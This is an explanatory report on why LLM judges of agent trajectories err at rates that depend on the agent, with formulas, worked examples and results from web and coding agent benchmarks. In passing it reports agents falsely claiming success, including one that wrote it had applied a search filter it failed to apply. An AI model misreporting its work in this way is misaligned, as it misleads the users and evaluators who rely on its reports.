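# Judge error rates that depend on which agent produced the trajectory

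## What it means for a judge's errors to depend on the agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as opening a web page, running a command, editing a file or talking to a customer, and uses the result to choose the next one. Developers want to know how often an agent succeeds, and whether it succeeds more often than a rival or its previous version. Many use a second language model, the *judge*, to read the record of each run and decide whether the agent succeeded.

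If a judge's error rates are the same for every agent, its mistakes mostly make differences between agents harder to see. Statisticians call the error *differential* when the judge passes a larger share of one agent's failed runs than of another's, or rejects a larger share of its successful ones. Part of the gap between the two agents' scores then comes from the grading and would be there even if the agents were equally good.

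### Trajectories and what a judge reads

A *trajectory* is the record of an agent's run. For web agents, *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), ..., oₙ, where each o is an observation of the browser, each a is an action such as a click, and each r is the reasoning the agent wrote down for that action. Trajectories of coding and customer-service agents have the same structure, except that the observations are command outputs or a customer's replies, and the run ends in a patch (a set of edits to the code) or a changed database.

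The older ways to grade a run are for a benchmark's designers to write rules for each task or for experts to read the trajectories. Experts are slow and expensive. Rules take expert time too, and they are rigid. Lù and colleagues found that the official rules of the web benchmarks recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts counted as successes. In one task, the rule accepts only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so an agent that names the right park in a full sentence fails. A language model can read any trajectory on any task at little cost, and researchers also use its verdicts to pick runs for training new agents.

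Designers give judges quite different inputs. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, showed judges of coding agents only the repository name, the issue to fix and the final patch. Judges of customer-service agents got the company's policy and the whole conversation, including tool calls and their results. Among web judges, one design takes the agent's thoughts and actions plus the final screen. Another takes another model's summary of how the page changed from step to step, gives a rating from 1 to 5, and counts 4 or 5 as success. The simpler judge that Lù and colleagues built reads the agent's actions and reasoning, and either the last screenshot or the last accessibility tree (a text outline of the page).

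A judge's errors depend on what it is shown. With only the final screenshot, a judge based on GPT-4o mini recognised 78.3% of successful web runs. With only the accessibility tree, it recognised 86.1% but also passed more failed runs. With both, its results fell in between. A judge that reads the agent's reasoning may also accept false claims in it. In one run, an agent repeatedly tried and failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its explanation and passed the run.

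### Reference labels and their flaws

To call a verdict wrong, a researcher must compare it with a *reference label*. Studies of agent judges use three kinds of reference label, and all three contain errors.

The first is an expert's verdict. For AgentRewardBench, six web-agent researchers labelled 1,302 trajectories from four agents and discussed the ambiguous ones until they agreed. A second annotator labelled the GPT-4o agent's runs on the WebArena benchmark, and the two labels matched on 89.3% of them. Li counts 84 doubly labelled runs in the benchmark's test portion, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). The experts therefore disagreed on about nine runs in 84. Because the double labels cover only one agent on one benchmark, we can't use them to tell whether experts find some agents harder to grade than others.

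Coding benchmarks use test results to label patches as correct or incorrect. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues screened by people, counts an issue as resolved when the repository's tests pass. But tests can check for something the issue never mentioned, and they can pass a patch that only partly fixes the bug. To gauge how often the labels are wrong, Li had another model, GPT-5.5, re-examine 489 patches with access to the maintainers' fix but not the test results. Its verdict differed from the test result on 41 of the 175 patches that failed the tests but that most judges accepted, and on 86 of the 175 that passed but that most judges rejected. Where all the judges agreed with the tests, it differed on only 4 of 139. These figures don't estimate the tests' overall error rate, because wrong labels should be more common where judges and tests disagree. GPT-5.5 may also make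 some of the same mistakes as the judges. Still, some apparent judge errors are presumably test errors.

On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, the label depends on the final state of a database. A run succeeds if the right refund or booking is there at the end, regardless of how the agent got there. For example, the policies forbid an agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn, but the database check ignores that rule. A judge instructed to assess whether the agent followed the policy is therefore applying a somewhat stricter standard than the one used for the label.

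Below, "judge error" always means disagreement with a reference label, which can itself be wrong. This problem is well known in medical statistics. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, warn that treating one fallible observer as error-free, such as a senior clinician compared with junior students, biases the error rates calculated for everyone else. Disagreement with the label is usually close enough to the judge's true error, but the gap becomes a real concern if the labels are wrong more often for some agents than for others.

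### False acceptance, false rejection and the Youden index

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and, by the reference labels, solves 40 of them. A judge reads all 100 trajectories. The counts here are invented:

| | Reference: success | Reference: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes the run | 36 | 15 | 51 |
| Judge fails the run | 4 | 45 | 49 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The *false acceptance rate*, often called the false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of failed trajectories that the judge passes, here 15 of 60, or 25%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of successful trajectories that the judge fails, here 4 of 40, or 10%. Its complement, 90%, is the true-positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity. The *Youden index*, J, is TPR minus FPR, here 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. A perfect judge has a J of 1, while a judge that tossed a coin would have a J of 0 because it would pass successes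 and failures equally often.

The two error rates are preferable to the more familiar *precision*, the share of passed runs that were successes, because each error rate is calculated within a single column of the table. Precision in this example is 36 of 51, or 71%. (Lù and colleagues report precision for the 12 judges they tested, and none got above 70%.) If the same judge, with the same two error rates, grades a weaker agent that solves only 20 tasks in 100, it passes 18 of the 20 successes and 20 of the 80 failures, and its precision drops to 47%. Walter and Irwig make the same observation about medical tests, whose predictive values change with the prevalence of a disease even when sensitivity and specificity do not. A difference in precision between two agents is therefore not evidence that the judge errs differently about them.

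### Differential and non-differential error

The vocabulary comes from epidemiology, where investigators compare disease rates between groups and must rely on imperfect diagnoses. Irwin Bross took up the problem in 1954. One illustration was a large mental health survey. Investigators can't send a psychiatrist to every respondent, so they classify respondents by whether their questionnaire scores fall above or below a cut-off, which labels some healthy people as ill and some ill people as healthy. Grading agents with a judge is similar. The judge plays the role of the questionnaire, and expert review, which is too expensive to use on every trajectory, plays the role of the psychiatrist.

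Early work mostly assumed that the errors were equal in the groups being compared. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson stated this assumption explicitly in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968) and noted that, with equal error rates, misclassification can hide part of a real difference but never exaggerate it. That guarantee is lost when the error rates differ. Goldberg's *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference* (1975) pointed out that actual screening tests violate the usual assumptions, and traced most of the resulting bias to the false-positive rates, especially the gap between the two groups' rates. A later brief report, *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be*, gives examples in which even approximately equal errors do not guarantee an understated difference.

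Misclassification is *non-differential* when its probability is the same in every group, and *differential* when it is not. Recent papers on language-model judges usually credit this distinction to Bross and to a 1977 paper by Copeland and colleagues. *Information bias*, a chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), gives an example of differential misclassification. Women who work night shifts may go to breast cancer screening less often than other women, so doctors miss more of their cancers or find them late. A study of recorded cancer rates in night and day workers is then partly comparing how often each group goes to screening.

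In agent evaluation, the agents correspond to the groups, success to the disease, and the judge's verdict to the diagnosis. The judge's error is non-differential if its false acceptance rate and false rejection rate are each the same across all the agents being compared. If either rate varies between agents, the error is differential.

A judge with a good overall score can still have error rates that depend on the agent. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied an automatic scorer that flagged unsupported claims in language models' answers under six kinds of prompt. The groups here are prompts rather than agents, but the same reasoning applies. In a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer reached a high F1 (a measure that combines precision with the true-positive rate) of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under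 another. Those two rates come from 1 of 38 answers and 7 of 21, and a test for any difference among the six prompts was not significant, so the size of the spread is uncertain. A separate check on 300 matched cases gives stronger evidence. The scorer measured a gap of 9.3 points between two of the prompts, while the reference rater found a gap of 2.3.

A judge's error rates can depend on the agent even when the judge doesn't know which agent it is reading, because agents produce different kinds of work, especially when they fail. Li's coding judges never saw an agent's name, but every judge rejected all 271 empty patches in the data, where the agent had submitted nothing. An agent that tends to fail this way will have a low false acceptance rate with almost any judge. Another agent may fail just as often by submitting a tidy, well-named change to the wrong function, which a judge can catch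 only by understanding the code. Style can also matter, since some agents announce success more firmly than others, and so can length, since a fatal step is easier to miss in the middle of a long run. Similarly, Walter and Irwig note that the error rates of mammography may depend on a woman's age because breast tissue changes with age.

A judge's errors can be differential without favouritism. One agent's failures may be harder to spot, so that even a careful human would miss them. The resulting error distorts the scores as much as favouritism would.

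### Equal overall or equal on the same task

"The same error rates for both agents" can mean two things, and they come apart because agents fail on different tasks.

Take two tasks, X and Y, and two agents that each attempt both tasks 100 times. Agent A fails X 80 times and Y 20 times. Agent B fails X 20 times and Y 80 times. Each agent therefore succeeds in 100 runs out of 200. Failures on X are easy to recognise and failures on Y are not. Here is how many failures two imaginary judges accept:

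| | Failures on X accepted | Failures on Y accepted | All failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, agent A | 8 of 80 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| Judge 1, agent B | 2 of 20 (10%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Judge 2, agent A | 8 of 80 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| Judge 2, agent B | 1 of 20 (5%) | 17 of 80 (21%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

On each task, Judge 1 has the same false acceptance rate for both agents. Its overall rates still differ by 24 points because most of B's failures are on the task where failures are hard to see. If this judge also passed every success, it would score A at 59% and B at 71%, although the two agents are equally good. Judge 2 has a lower false acceptance rate for B than for A on both tasks, but its overall rates for the two agents are the same.

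Li calls a judge *marginally* non-differential when its overall error rates match across agents, and *conditionally* non-differential when they match on the same task with the same reference label. As the example shows, neither property implies the other. The same thing happens with successes. If a new version of an agent starts to solve tasks whose solutions are hard to recognise, the judge's overall false rejection rate for that version goes up, even if its error rates on each task are the same for all versions.

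Which of the two matters depends on the question. The overall rates, together with the agent's true success rate, determine the score an agent receives, so a developer needs them to know how wrong a leaderboard is. But they combine the effect of the agent with the effect of its tasks. To separate the two, Li uses the *within-task contrast*, which compares how often a judge accepts one agent's trajectories with how often it accepts other agents' trajectories on the same task with the same label, and averages the difference over tasks. If every other agent solved a task, a failed run on it has no other failure to be compared with, and a wrong label directly affects the comparison. Two failures on one task can also be very different, such as an empty patch and a near miss, but such differences are a large part of what the contrast should pick up.

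The remaining question is which agents' failures real judges accept too easily, and which agents' successes they reject. If the rates differ between agents, the cause could be confident wording, failures that resemble solutions, habits that a strict judge penalises but that don't affect the label, or a judge and an agent built on the same family of models. Anyone choosing between two agents also needs to know how often these differences change which one scores higher.

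## How unequal errors shrink, exaggerate or reverse a difference between agents

An agent's judged score is the share of its runs that the judge passes. Some of those runs are real successes that the judge recognises, and the rest are failures that it lets through. For an agent that truly succeeds on a share p of its tasks, the judged score q is therefore

q = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p) = FPR + J·p

because J is TPR minus FPR. The judge in the earlier 100-run example had an FPR of 0.25 and a J of 0.65, and the agent solved 40% of its tasks. That gives 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.51, which matches the 51 runs the judge passed.

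The judged score is a straight-line function of the true success rate. An agent that never succeeds still scores FPR, and each extra point of real success adds only J points. If the error rates are the same for all agents and J is positive, the judge ranks the agents correctly, given enough tasks. Differential error gives each agent its own line, so a weaker agent can score higher than a stronger one.

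### Splitting the judged gap

Suppose an old agent o and a new agent n attempt the same tasks. Write D_H for the true gap, p_n − p_o, and D_J for the judged gap, q_n − q_o. Li adapts a classical result on misclassification to this comparison:

D_J = δ + J_o·D_H

δ = ΔTPR·p_n + ΔFPR·(1 − p_n)

Here ΔTPR and ΔFPR are the new agent's rates minus the old agent's.

The two terms can be derived by supposing that the judge graded the new agent with the old agent's error rates. The new agent would then score FPR_o + J_o·p_n, which differs from the old agent's score by J_o·D_H, the true gap shrunk by the judge's imperfect ability to tell successes from failures. The new agent's actual score differs from this hypothetical score by δ, the part of the judged gap that comes from unequal error.

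If the error rates are equal, δ is zero and the judged gap is J times the true gap. If they are unequal and J_o is positive, the judged gap has the wrong sign exactly when δ has the opposite sign to the true gap and |δ| is greater than J_o·|D_H|.

The weights in δ determine which kind of error matters more. For an agent that solves 20% of its tasks, a ten-point rise in FPR adds eight points to its score, while a ten-point rise in TPR adds two. For an agent that solves 80%, the same rise in FPR adds two points and the rise in TPR adds eight. This fits Goldberg's finding that false positives cause most of the bias in medical screening. Most people screened are healthy, so nearly all the weight falls on ΔFPR.

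Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives the same formula for companies deciding whether to release a new version of a product, and also bounds δ. Since δ is a weighted average of ΔTPR and ΔFPR, |δ| can't exceed the larger of |ΔTPR| and |ΔFPR|. If neither rate differs by more than three points between two versions, and J_o is 0.6, a true gap of more than five points can't reverse, because it shrinks to more than three points and δ can offset at most three.

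### One true gap under three judges

Suppose agent A truly succeeds on 60% of tasks and agent B on 50%, and three judges all accept 85% of each agent's successes. The judges differ only in how many failures they accept from each agent.

| Judge | FPR for A | FPR for B | A's judged score | B's judged score | Judged lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error | 25% | 25% | 61% | 55% | 6 points |
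| Lenient toward A | 40% | 10% | 67% | 47.5% | 19.5 points |
| Lenient toward B | 10% | 40% | 55% | 62.5% | −7.5 points |

The judge with equal error has a J of 0.60 and shrinks the ten-point gap to six. For the other two, treat B as the old agent. With leniency toward A, 7.5 points of the true gap survive and δ adds 12. With leniency toward B, 4.5 points survive and δ subtracts 12, so the weaker agent wins. (Treating A as the old agent changes how the gap splits, to 15 points for B against 7.5 for A, but B's judged lead is still 7.5.)

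Leniency toward the stronger agent therefore widens the judged gap, and leniency toward the weaker one narrows it or can reverse it. Slight leniency toward the stronger agent can make the comparison more accurate, because it offsets the shrinkage. If the judge accepted 35% of A's failures and 25% of B's, it would score them at 65% and 55%, which matches the true gap of ten points. So a correct judged gap doesn't show that the judge's error rates are equal for both agents.

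The format in which a judge answers can change how often its systematic error pushes toward reversing a difference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compares confidence rules for question-answering systems rather than agents. When the judges used a five-point scale, their systematic error ran opposite to the difference found by human raters in 29 of 48 comparisons for a DeepSeek judge and 21 for a MiniMax judge. When the judges only picked an error category, which a fixed table converted to a score, this happened in four comparisons for each judge.

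### Close pairs and large samples

As the agents' true success rates get closer, the part of the gap that survives the judge's errors shrinks, but δ may not shrink. Suppose the judge has the same TPR of 85% as before and accepts 25% of B's failures. If A solves 60% of tasks and B solves 50%, the judge's FPR must be 15 points lower for A than for B to erase A's measured lead. If A solves only 52%, 1.2 points of its 2-point lead survive, and an FPR 2.5 points lower for A is enough to erase them.

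False rejections can also reverse a difference. In Schultzberg's example, a judge rejects 95% of failures from both versions of an agent, but it recognises 90% of the old version's successes and only 87% of the new version's. The new version truly succeeds on 65% of tasks, two points more than the old one. The judge's J of 0.85 shrinks that improvement to 1.7 points, and the lower recognition rate subtracts 0.03 × 65, or 1.95 points, so the new version scores 0.25 points below the old one.

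Gaps of this size are common. Li chose 20 pairs of coding-agent versions before seeing any verdicts, and in half of those pairs the two versions differ by less than five points on the reference tests.

Running more tasks reduces random noise but doesn't change δ. With the judge that is lenient toward B, if each agent attempts its own random sample of 100 tasks, a 95% interval for B's judged lead runs from about −6 to +21 points, and a careful developer would call the comparison undecided. With 2,000 tasks each, the interval runs from about +4.5 to +10.5 points, and the same developer would be confident in the wrong agent.

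### When same-task error is equal

As the example of tasks X and Y showed, a judge's overall error rates can differ between agents even when it treats their work on each task alike. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show that this also happens when the judge's accuracy depends on features of the trajectory, such as its length or number of tool calls. An agent's TPR is then the judge's average accuracy over that agent's successful runs.

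Suppose a judge recognises 90% of short successful runs and 40% of long ones, whichever agent produced them. If 80% of A's successes are short but only 20% of B's are, the judge's TPR is 80% for A and 50% for B.

Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict can widen the difference between the agents' TPRs. Ameur and colleagues show that independent repeat calls push accuracy on each type of trajectory further from 50%. With three calls, the recognition rate rises to 97% for short runs and falls to 35% for long ones. The two agents' TPRs become about 85% and 48%, so the difference grows from 30 points to 37. With other starting accuracies, majority voting could reduce the difference.

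Li derives the effect of the task mix on the judged gap, for a judge whose error rates vary from task to task but are the same for both agents on each task. If both agents solve a task, or both fail it, the judge is equally likely to pass either run, so on average the task adds nothing to the judged gap. Only tasks that one agent solves and the other fails contribute. Out of N tasks, let the new agent gain N₊ that the old one failed and lose N₋ that the old one solved. Let J₊ and J₋ be the judge's average J on the gained and lost tasks. The expected judged gap is then

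D_J = (N₊J₊ − N₋J₋) / N

For example, suppose that out of 100 tasks, A alone solves 25, B alone solves 15, and both solve another 35, so their success rates are again 60% and 50%. If J is 0.6 on both the 25 and the 15, A's judged lead is six points. If J is 0.4 on the 25 tasks only A solves and 0.8 on the 15 only B solves, A's judged lead is (25 × 0.4 − 15 × 0.8)/100, or minus two points. The judge then ranks B above A, even though its error rates on each task are the same for both agents. Swapping the two values of J raises A's judged lead to 14 points.

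An uneven task mix makes the agents' overall TPR or FPR differ, so δ already includes its effect and the first decomposition doesn't need a third term.

To isolate this effect, Li predicted each agent's judged score from the judge's verdicts on other agents' runs, matched by task and reference label. The error in the predicted comparison is the *task-mix component*, which also includes the ordinary shrinkage. The remaining error is the agent-specific part. On the coding pairs, the agent-specific part averaged 6.4 points in size and the task-mix part 3.5. The total error averaged 3.8 points, so the two parts must often have had opposite signs. On the web agents of AgentRewardBench, the parts were about equal, at 4.0 and 4.6 points. Because the split relies on a prediction from other agents' runs, Li doesn't treat it as proof of what caused each part.

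The formula also implies that a judge's average J can misstate how much a difference between agents shrinks. On AgentRewardBench, J was 0.67 on tasks where two agents had the same outcome but 0.55 on tasks where their outcomes differed, the only tasks that count for the comparison. Most of the drop came from failed runs, which the judges accepted 21.8% of the time when the other agent solved the task and 13.0% of the time when both agents failed. Wrong reference labels may explain some of the drop. If both agents fail a task but one run is wrongly labelled a success, the task is counted among those with different outcomes, and a judge that correctly rejects both runs is marked wrong on one of them.

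### Why overall accuracy does not reveal the problem

Researchers usually report a single figure for a judge, such as accuracy or F1 over all the runs they checked. For the three hypothetical judges above, overall accuracy is 80.5% with equal error, 81.3% with leniency toward A and 79.8% with leniency toward B. These accuracies differ by at most 1.5 points, yet the judged results range from a 19.5-point lead for A to a 7.5-point lead for B. The judge that is lenient toward A has the highest accuracy, even though it exaggerates the gap the most.

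Crayton's scorer is a real example. It had a high overall F1, but its false-positive rate seemed to vary between prompts. In that study, six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. Some prompts only asked the model to reconsider, and others pressed it to answer as if the invented thing were real.

The largest distortion was between a prompt that expressed certainty about the model's knowledge and one that neutrally asked for reconsideration. The gap between them was 9.3 points with the scorer and 2.3 with the reference rater, an overstatement of 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). The 95% interval for the reference difference runs from −3.2 to 7.8, so a researcher who trusted the scorer would have reported an effect that the reference labels don't establish.

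On another pair of prompts, the same scorer nearly matched the reference rater, with a gap of 16.3 points against 16.7. On a third pair, it reported 11.3 points against the reference rater's 7.0. The scorer and the reference rater agreed on which prompt did better in all three comparisons. Accuracy on one comparison is therefore weak evidence that a scorer will be accurate on the next. The reference raters in this study were also language models, and changing seven of the 600 labels behind the 2.3-point difference could erase it, so its exact size is uncertain.

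Even the scorer's overall F1 depends on which answers the researcher checks. It was 0.916 on the balanced sample but 0.669 on a separate sample of 550 answers that Crayton deliberately filled with hard cases. Neither figure measures how the errors divide between two prompts.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* tests the effect of where a judge's errors fall, separately from how many it makes. One judge had preferred the wrong rule on a set of trivia answers. The researchers reshuffled its errors among answers with the same dataset, source model and label, which changed the placement of the errors but not their number. The wrong rule was still preferred in only 8.2% of the reshuffles, so the judge's mistake arose mainly because its errors fell on answers that favoured one rule.

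Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove limits on what a judge's agreement rate can guarantee. Suppose a judge agrees with the reference on a share r of each model's answers. The disagreements could all be failures that the judge accepted, which would raise the model's score by 1 − r, or successes that it rejected, which would lower the score by the same amount. The judge could raise one model's score and lower the other's, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only when the true gap is larger than 2(1 − r).

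That threshold is high for ordinary judges. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended chat questions, language-model judges agree with experts about 85% of the time. That rate would guarantee the correct order of two models only if their true scores differed by more than 30 points. To guarantee it for a gap of two points, agreement would have to exceed 99% for both models. This is a worst case, since real judges usually make both kinds of mistake with every model, but a developer who knows only the agreement rate can't rule it out.

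### Judges weaker than the agents they grade

Dorner and colleagues call the judged score minus the true score the *judge bias*. A bias that is the same for every model doesn't affect the ranking. But equal error rates produce different biases when success rates differ. The equal-error judge in the table, for example, raises A's score by one point and B's by five, which narrows the gap without reversing it. The ranking reverses only if the bias falls faster than true performance rises, and Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen when a judge grades models better than itself.

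The proof concerns questions with two possible answers. The judge answers each question itself and marks a model's answer right if it matches the judge's. Every model being graded is strictly better than the judge, meaning it gets right every question the judge gets right and some others.

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of the questions, and every model also answers those correctly and gets the mark. On the other 20%, a model that answers correctly disagrees with the judge and loses the mark, while a model that makes the same mistake as the judge gains it. A model's judged score is therefore 80% plus its error rate. A model with 85% true accuracy scores 95%, and one with 95% true accuracy scores 85%. The judge ranks any number of such models in reverse order of true accuracy.

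This judge accepts every wrong answer from both models because it makes the same mistakes they do. It also rejects some of their right answers, and it rejects more from the better model. Its J is below zero for each model, although the judge itself answers four questions in five correctly.

Real models don't nest this neatly, and with more than two options a model and a judge can both be wrong without agreeing. Dorner and colleagues therefore gave two illustrations using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In one, they created fictitious improved versions of Claude Sonnet by correcting some of its wrong answers, then marked them against the answers of GPT-4, which had 84% accuracy on the exam. In the other, Llama 3 70B, which had 79% accuracy, graded the ten leading models on a public leaderboard. Llama's ranking differed strongly from the true one but didn't fully reverse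 it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency across many pairs of judge and model. When one model's answers were used as the answer key for grading the others, the grades usually overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Such leniency toward the weaker model shrinks the measured gap between two models and can reverse it.

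A judge of agents reads the work without having to produce its own answer, so it may notice a failed test in the log of a task it couldn't have solved. It may also miss a subtle mistake in a stronger agent's polished patch, which would favour that agent.

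## Whose failures are accepted: measurements on web and coding agents

Measuring how often a judge accepts each agent's failures requires several agents' runs on the same tasks, with a reference label and a judge's verdict for every run. In the largest such dataset, which covers 35 coding agents, judges accept stronger agents' failures much more often than weaker agents', even on the same task. Studies of web agents mostly suggest the same pattern, though with less evidence.

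### Four web agents with expert labels

Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench from 351 tasks in five existing benchmarks. The tasks range from online shopping and forum posts to office work in ServiceNow, a business platform. Four agents attempted them with the same software but different language models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama can't read images, so it skipped the 100 tasks that need them.

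Language-model judges accepted some failures that came close to success. In one task, a user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found the right box and put it in the cart but never bought it. Another agent found the driving time a user had asked for, then reported the task as unfeasible instead of giving the answer.

Li compared judge errors across agents on the 1,106 trajectories in the benchmark's test portion. According to the experts' labels, Claude succeeded in 33.0% of its runs and Llama in 17.0%, with the other two agents in between. The analysis covers 15 evaluators, 14 based on language models and one on the benchmarks' official rules.

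All 15 evaluators accepted Claude's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5.0 points on average, and accepted Llama's less often, by 6.7 points on average. They accepted GPT-4o's failures about as often as other agents'.

This unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 15 evaluators read the same trajectories and a few unusually convincing failures by Claude could sway them all. Li also compares Claude's failures with a group that includes Llama's, so judges that were strict only about Llama would appear to favour Claude. The evidence on Llama is firmer, with a 95% interval that excludes zero for 12 evaluators, compared with seven for Claude.

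Li also tested whether each evaluator's verdicts depended on the agent, by shuffling them among agents within groups of runs with the same task and label. After a correction for multiple tests, the verdicts of five of the 14 language-model evaluators varied more between agents than shuffling could explain. Li's plan had required at least half of the evaluators to show this.

The pattern suggests a *capability gradient*, in which judges accept more failures from agents with higher success rates. Li measured it with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between an agent's success rate and its within-task contrast for failures was positive for all 15 evaluators and averaged 0.80. But four agents can be ranked in only 24 ways, too few for any result to be conclusive, and chance alone would produce an association this strong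 about one time in six (p = 0.17).

Some figures from the same benchmark fit the gradient poorly. On the WebArena tasks, a GPT-4o judge overstated Qwen's success rate by 19 points, putting it at 52.6% when experts put it at 33.3%. It overstated Claude's rate by only nine points, although Claude was the strongest agent on those tasks. These overstatements combine both kinds of judge error and don't control for differences between tasks, but they show that the strongest agent doesn't always gain the most. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) notes that a GPT-4o mini judge even ranked GPT-4o above Claude, though experts ranked Claude first.

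### Six agents on live websites

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi et al., 2025) tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 real websites. At least two people labelled every run, and a third settled disagreements. The paper also introduces WebJudge, a judge that lists the task's key requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and then gives a verdict. WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because agents often claim things there that never happened.

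For each agent, Xue and colleagues report the human success rate h, the judged success rate q and the rate A at which judge and people agree. The false acceptance rate follows from these three. The disagreements, 1 − A, are the false acceptances plus the false rejections, each as a share of all runs. The difference q − h is the false acceptances minus the false rejections. Adding the two leaves twice the false acceptances, so

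FPR = [(1 − A) + (q − h)] / [2(1 − h)]

With GPT-4o as its model, the judge disagreed with people on 18.2% of the runs by OpenAI's Operator, the strongest agent, and overstated its success rate by 10.5 percentage points. The first figure is the share of runs wrongly accepted plus the share wrongly rejected, and the second is the difference between those shares, so the judge wrongly accepted half their sum, or 14.35% of all Operator's runs. Since Operator failed 38.7% of its runs, the judge accepted about 37% of its failures.

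The table gives the same calculation for every agent and three versions of the judge. In WebJudge-7B, a small trained model chooses the screenshots and a larger model gives the verdict.

| Agent | Human success rate | Failures accepted, GPT-4o | Failures accepted, o4-mini | Failures accepted, WebJudge-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 14% | 9% | 7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 14% | 6% | 5% |
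| Browser Use | 30.0% | 21% | 5% | 4% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 16% | 10% | 8% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 28% | 10% | 9% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 37% | 17% | 15% |

The more accurate versions accept fewer failures from every agent, but each accepts Operator's failures more than twice as often as it accepts those of the four weakest agents on average. The rate for Claude Computer Use 3.7 is clearly above that average only with GPT-4o. With o4-mini, it is about the same as SeeAct's.

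These overall rates don't separate the effect of the agent from the effect of its tasks. Operator solved 83% of the easy tasks, so its failures are mostly on harder ones, while the weaker agents also failed many easy tasks. Operator's runs are also unusually long, often with more than 100 screenshots, which gives a judge more chances to miss the step that caused the failure. Its 37% rate is based on only about 116 failures, so the margin of error is roughly nine points either way. A capability gradient would produce the pattern in the table, but a judge that struggles with hard tasks or long runs from any agent could too.

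### A stronger agent graded against a model's labels

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 and Fara-7B, a much smaller model, on three web benchmarks and checked the verdicts of each benchmark's own judge. All three judges accepted a larger share of GPT-5's failures than of Fara-7B's: 72% against 60% on WebVoyager, 49% against 23% on Online-Mind2Web, and 49% against 25% on WebTailBench.

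The reference labels here came from another language-model judge, the researchers' own Universal Verifier, which they had compared with human labels only on Fara-7B's runs. In a sample of 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, the Universal Verifier passed 8% of the runs that people had labeled failures and rejected 31% of those they had labeled successes.

Those rejections matter more for a stronger agent, because it has more successes that can be rejected. The Universal Verifier passed 48.6% of GPT-5's runs on Online-Mind2Web. If it errs at the same rates on these runs, GPT-5's true success rate would be about 67%, and about 40% of the runs labelled as failures would be successes. For Fara-7B, the same calculation puts that share at about 5%. A benchmark judge that correctly passed GPT-5's mislabelled runs would therefore appear to accept many failures.

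If the benchmark's judge accepts 88% of real successes, as it did in the human-labelled sample, and its errors are otherwise unrelated to the verifier's, the judge's corrected false acceptance rates are about 20% for Fara-7B and 23% for GPT-5, which removes almost all of the gap. This calculation is rough because the verifier's error rates on GPT-5's runs are unknown, but the comparison is weak evidence without human labels for the stronger agent.

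### Thirty-five coding agents on the same issues

The best evidence for a capability gradient comes from Li's main study. It uses mini-SWE-agent, a small program that lets a language model work on a code repository through the command line. Developers have run it with many models and posted the results on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Li found 35 submissions with complete enough records, then drew 250 issues at random from the benchmark. The weakest agent resolved 20.0% of those issues and the strongest 77.6%, as judged by the repositories' tests.

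Three judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, read each issue with the agent's patch. The prompt asked whether the patch would fix the problem as the maintainers would expect, pass the relevant tests and leave existing functions working. (A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding before it had finished. The verdicts it did give also varied by agent.)

Li predicted a capability gradient after seeing the pattern on AgentRewardBench but before reading any of the coding verdicts. The prediction is in a private repository, so outsiders can't check its date.

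| Judge | Lowest false acceptance rate for any agent | Median | Highest | Correlation of success rate with failure contrast | Correlation of success rate with Youden contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.5% | 65.7% | 95.0% | 0.83 | −0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.5% | 66.0% | 90.0% | 0.76 | −0.72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.0% | 40.0% | 69.0% | 0.87 | −0.74 |

The rates vary widely within each row. GPT-6 Sol, the strictest of the three judges, accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's, so a single false acceptance rate can't adequately describe it.

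The first three columns of figures are overall rates, so they partly reflect which issues each agent fails. The failure contrast (the within-task contrast for failed patches) removes that influence. Its correlation with the agents' success rates averages 0.82 across the three judges. When Li split the agents into a stronger and a weaker half, the average contrast was 21 to 26 points higher in the stronger half, depending on the judge.

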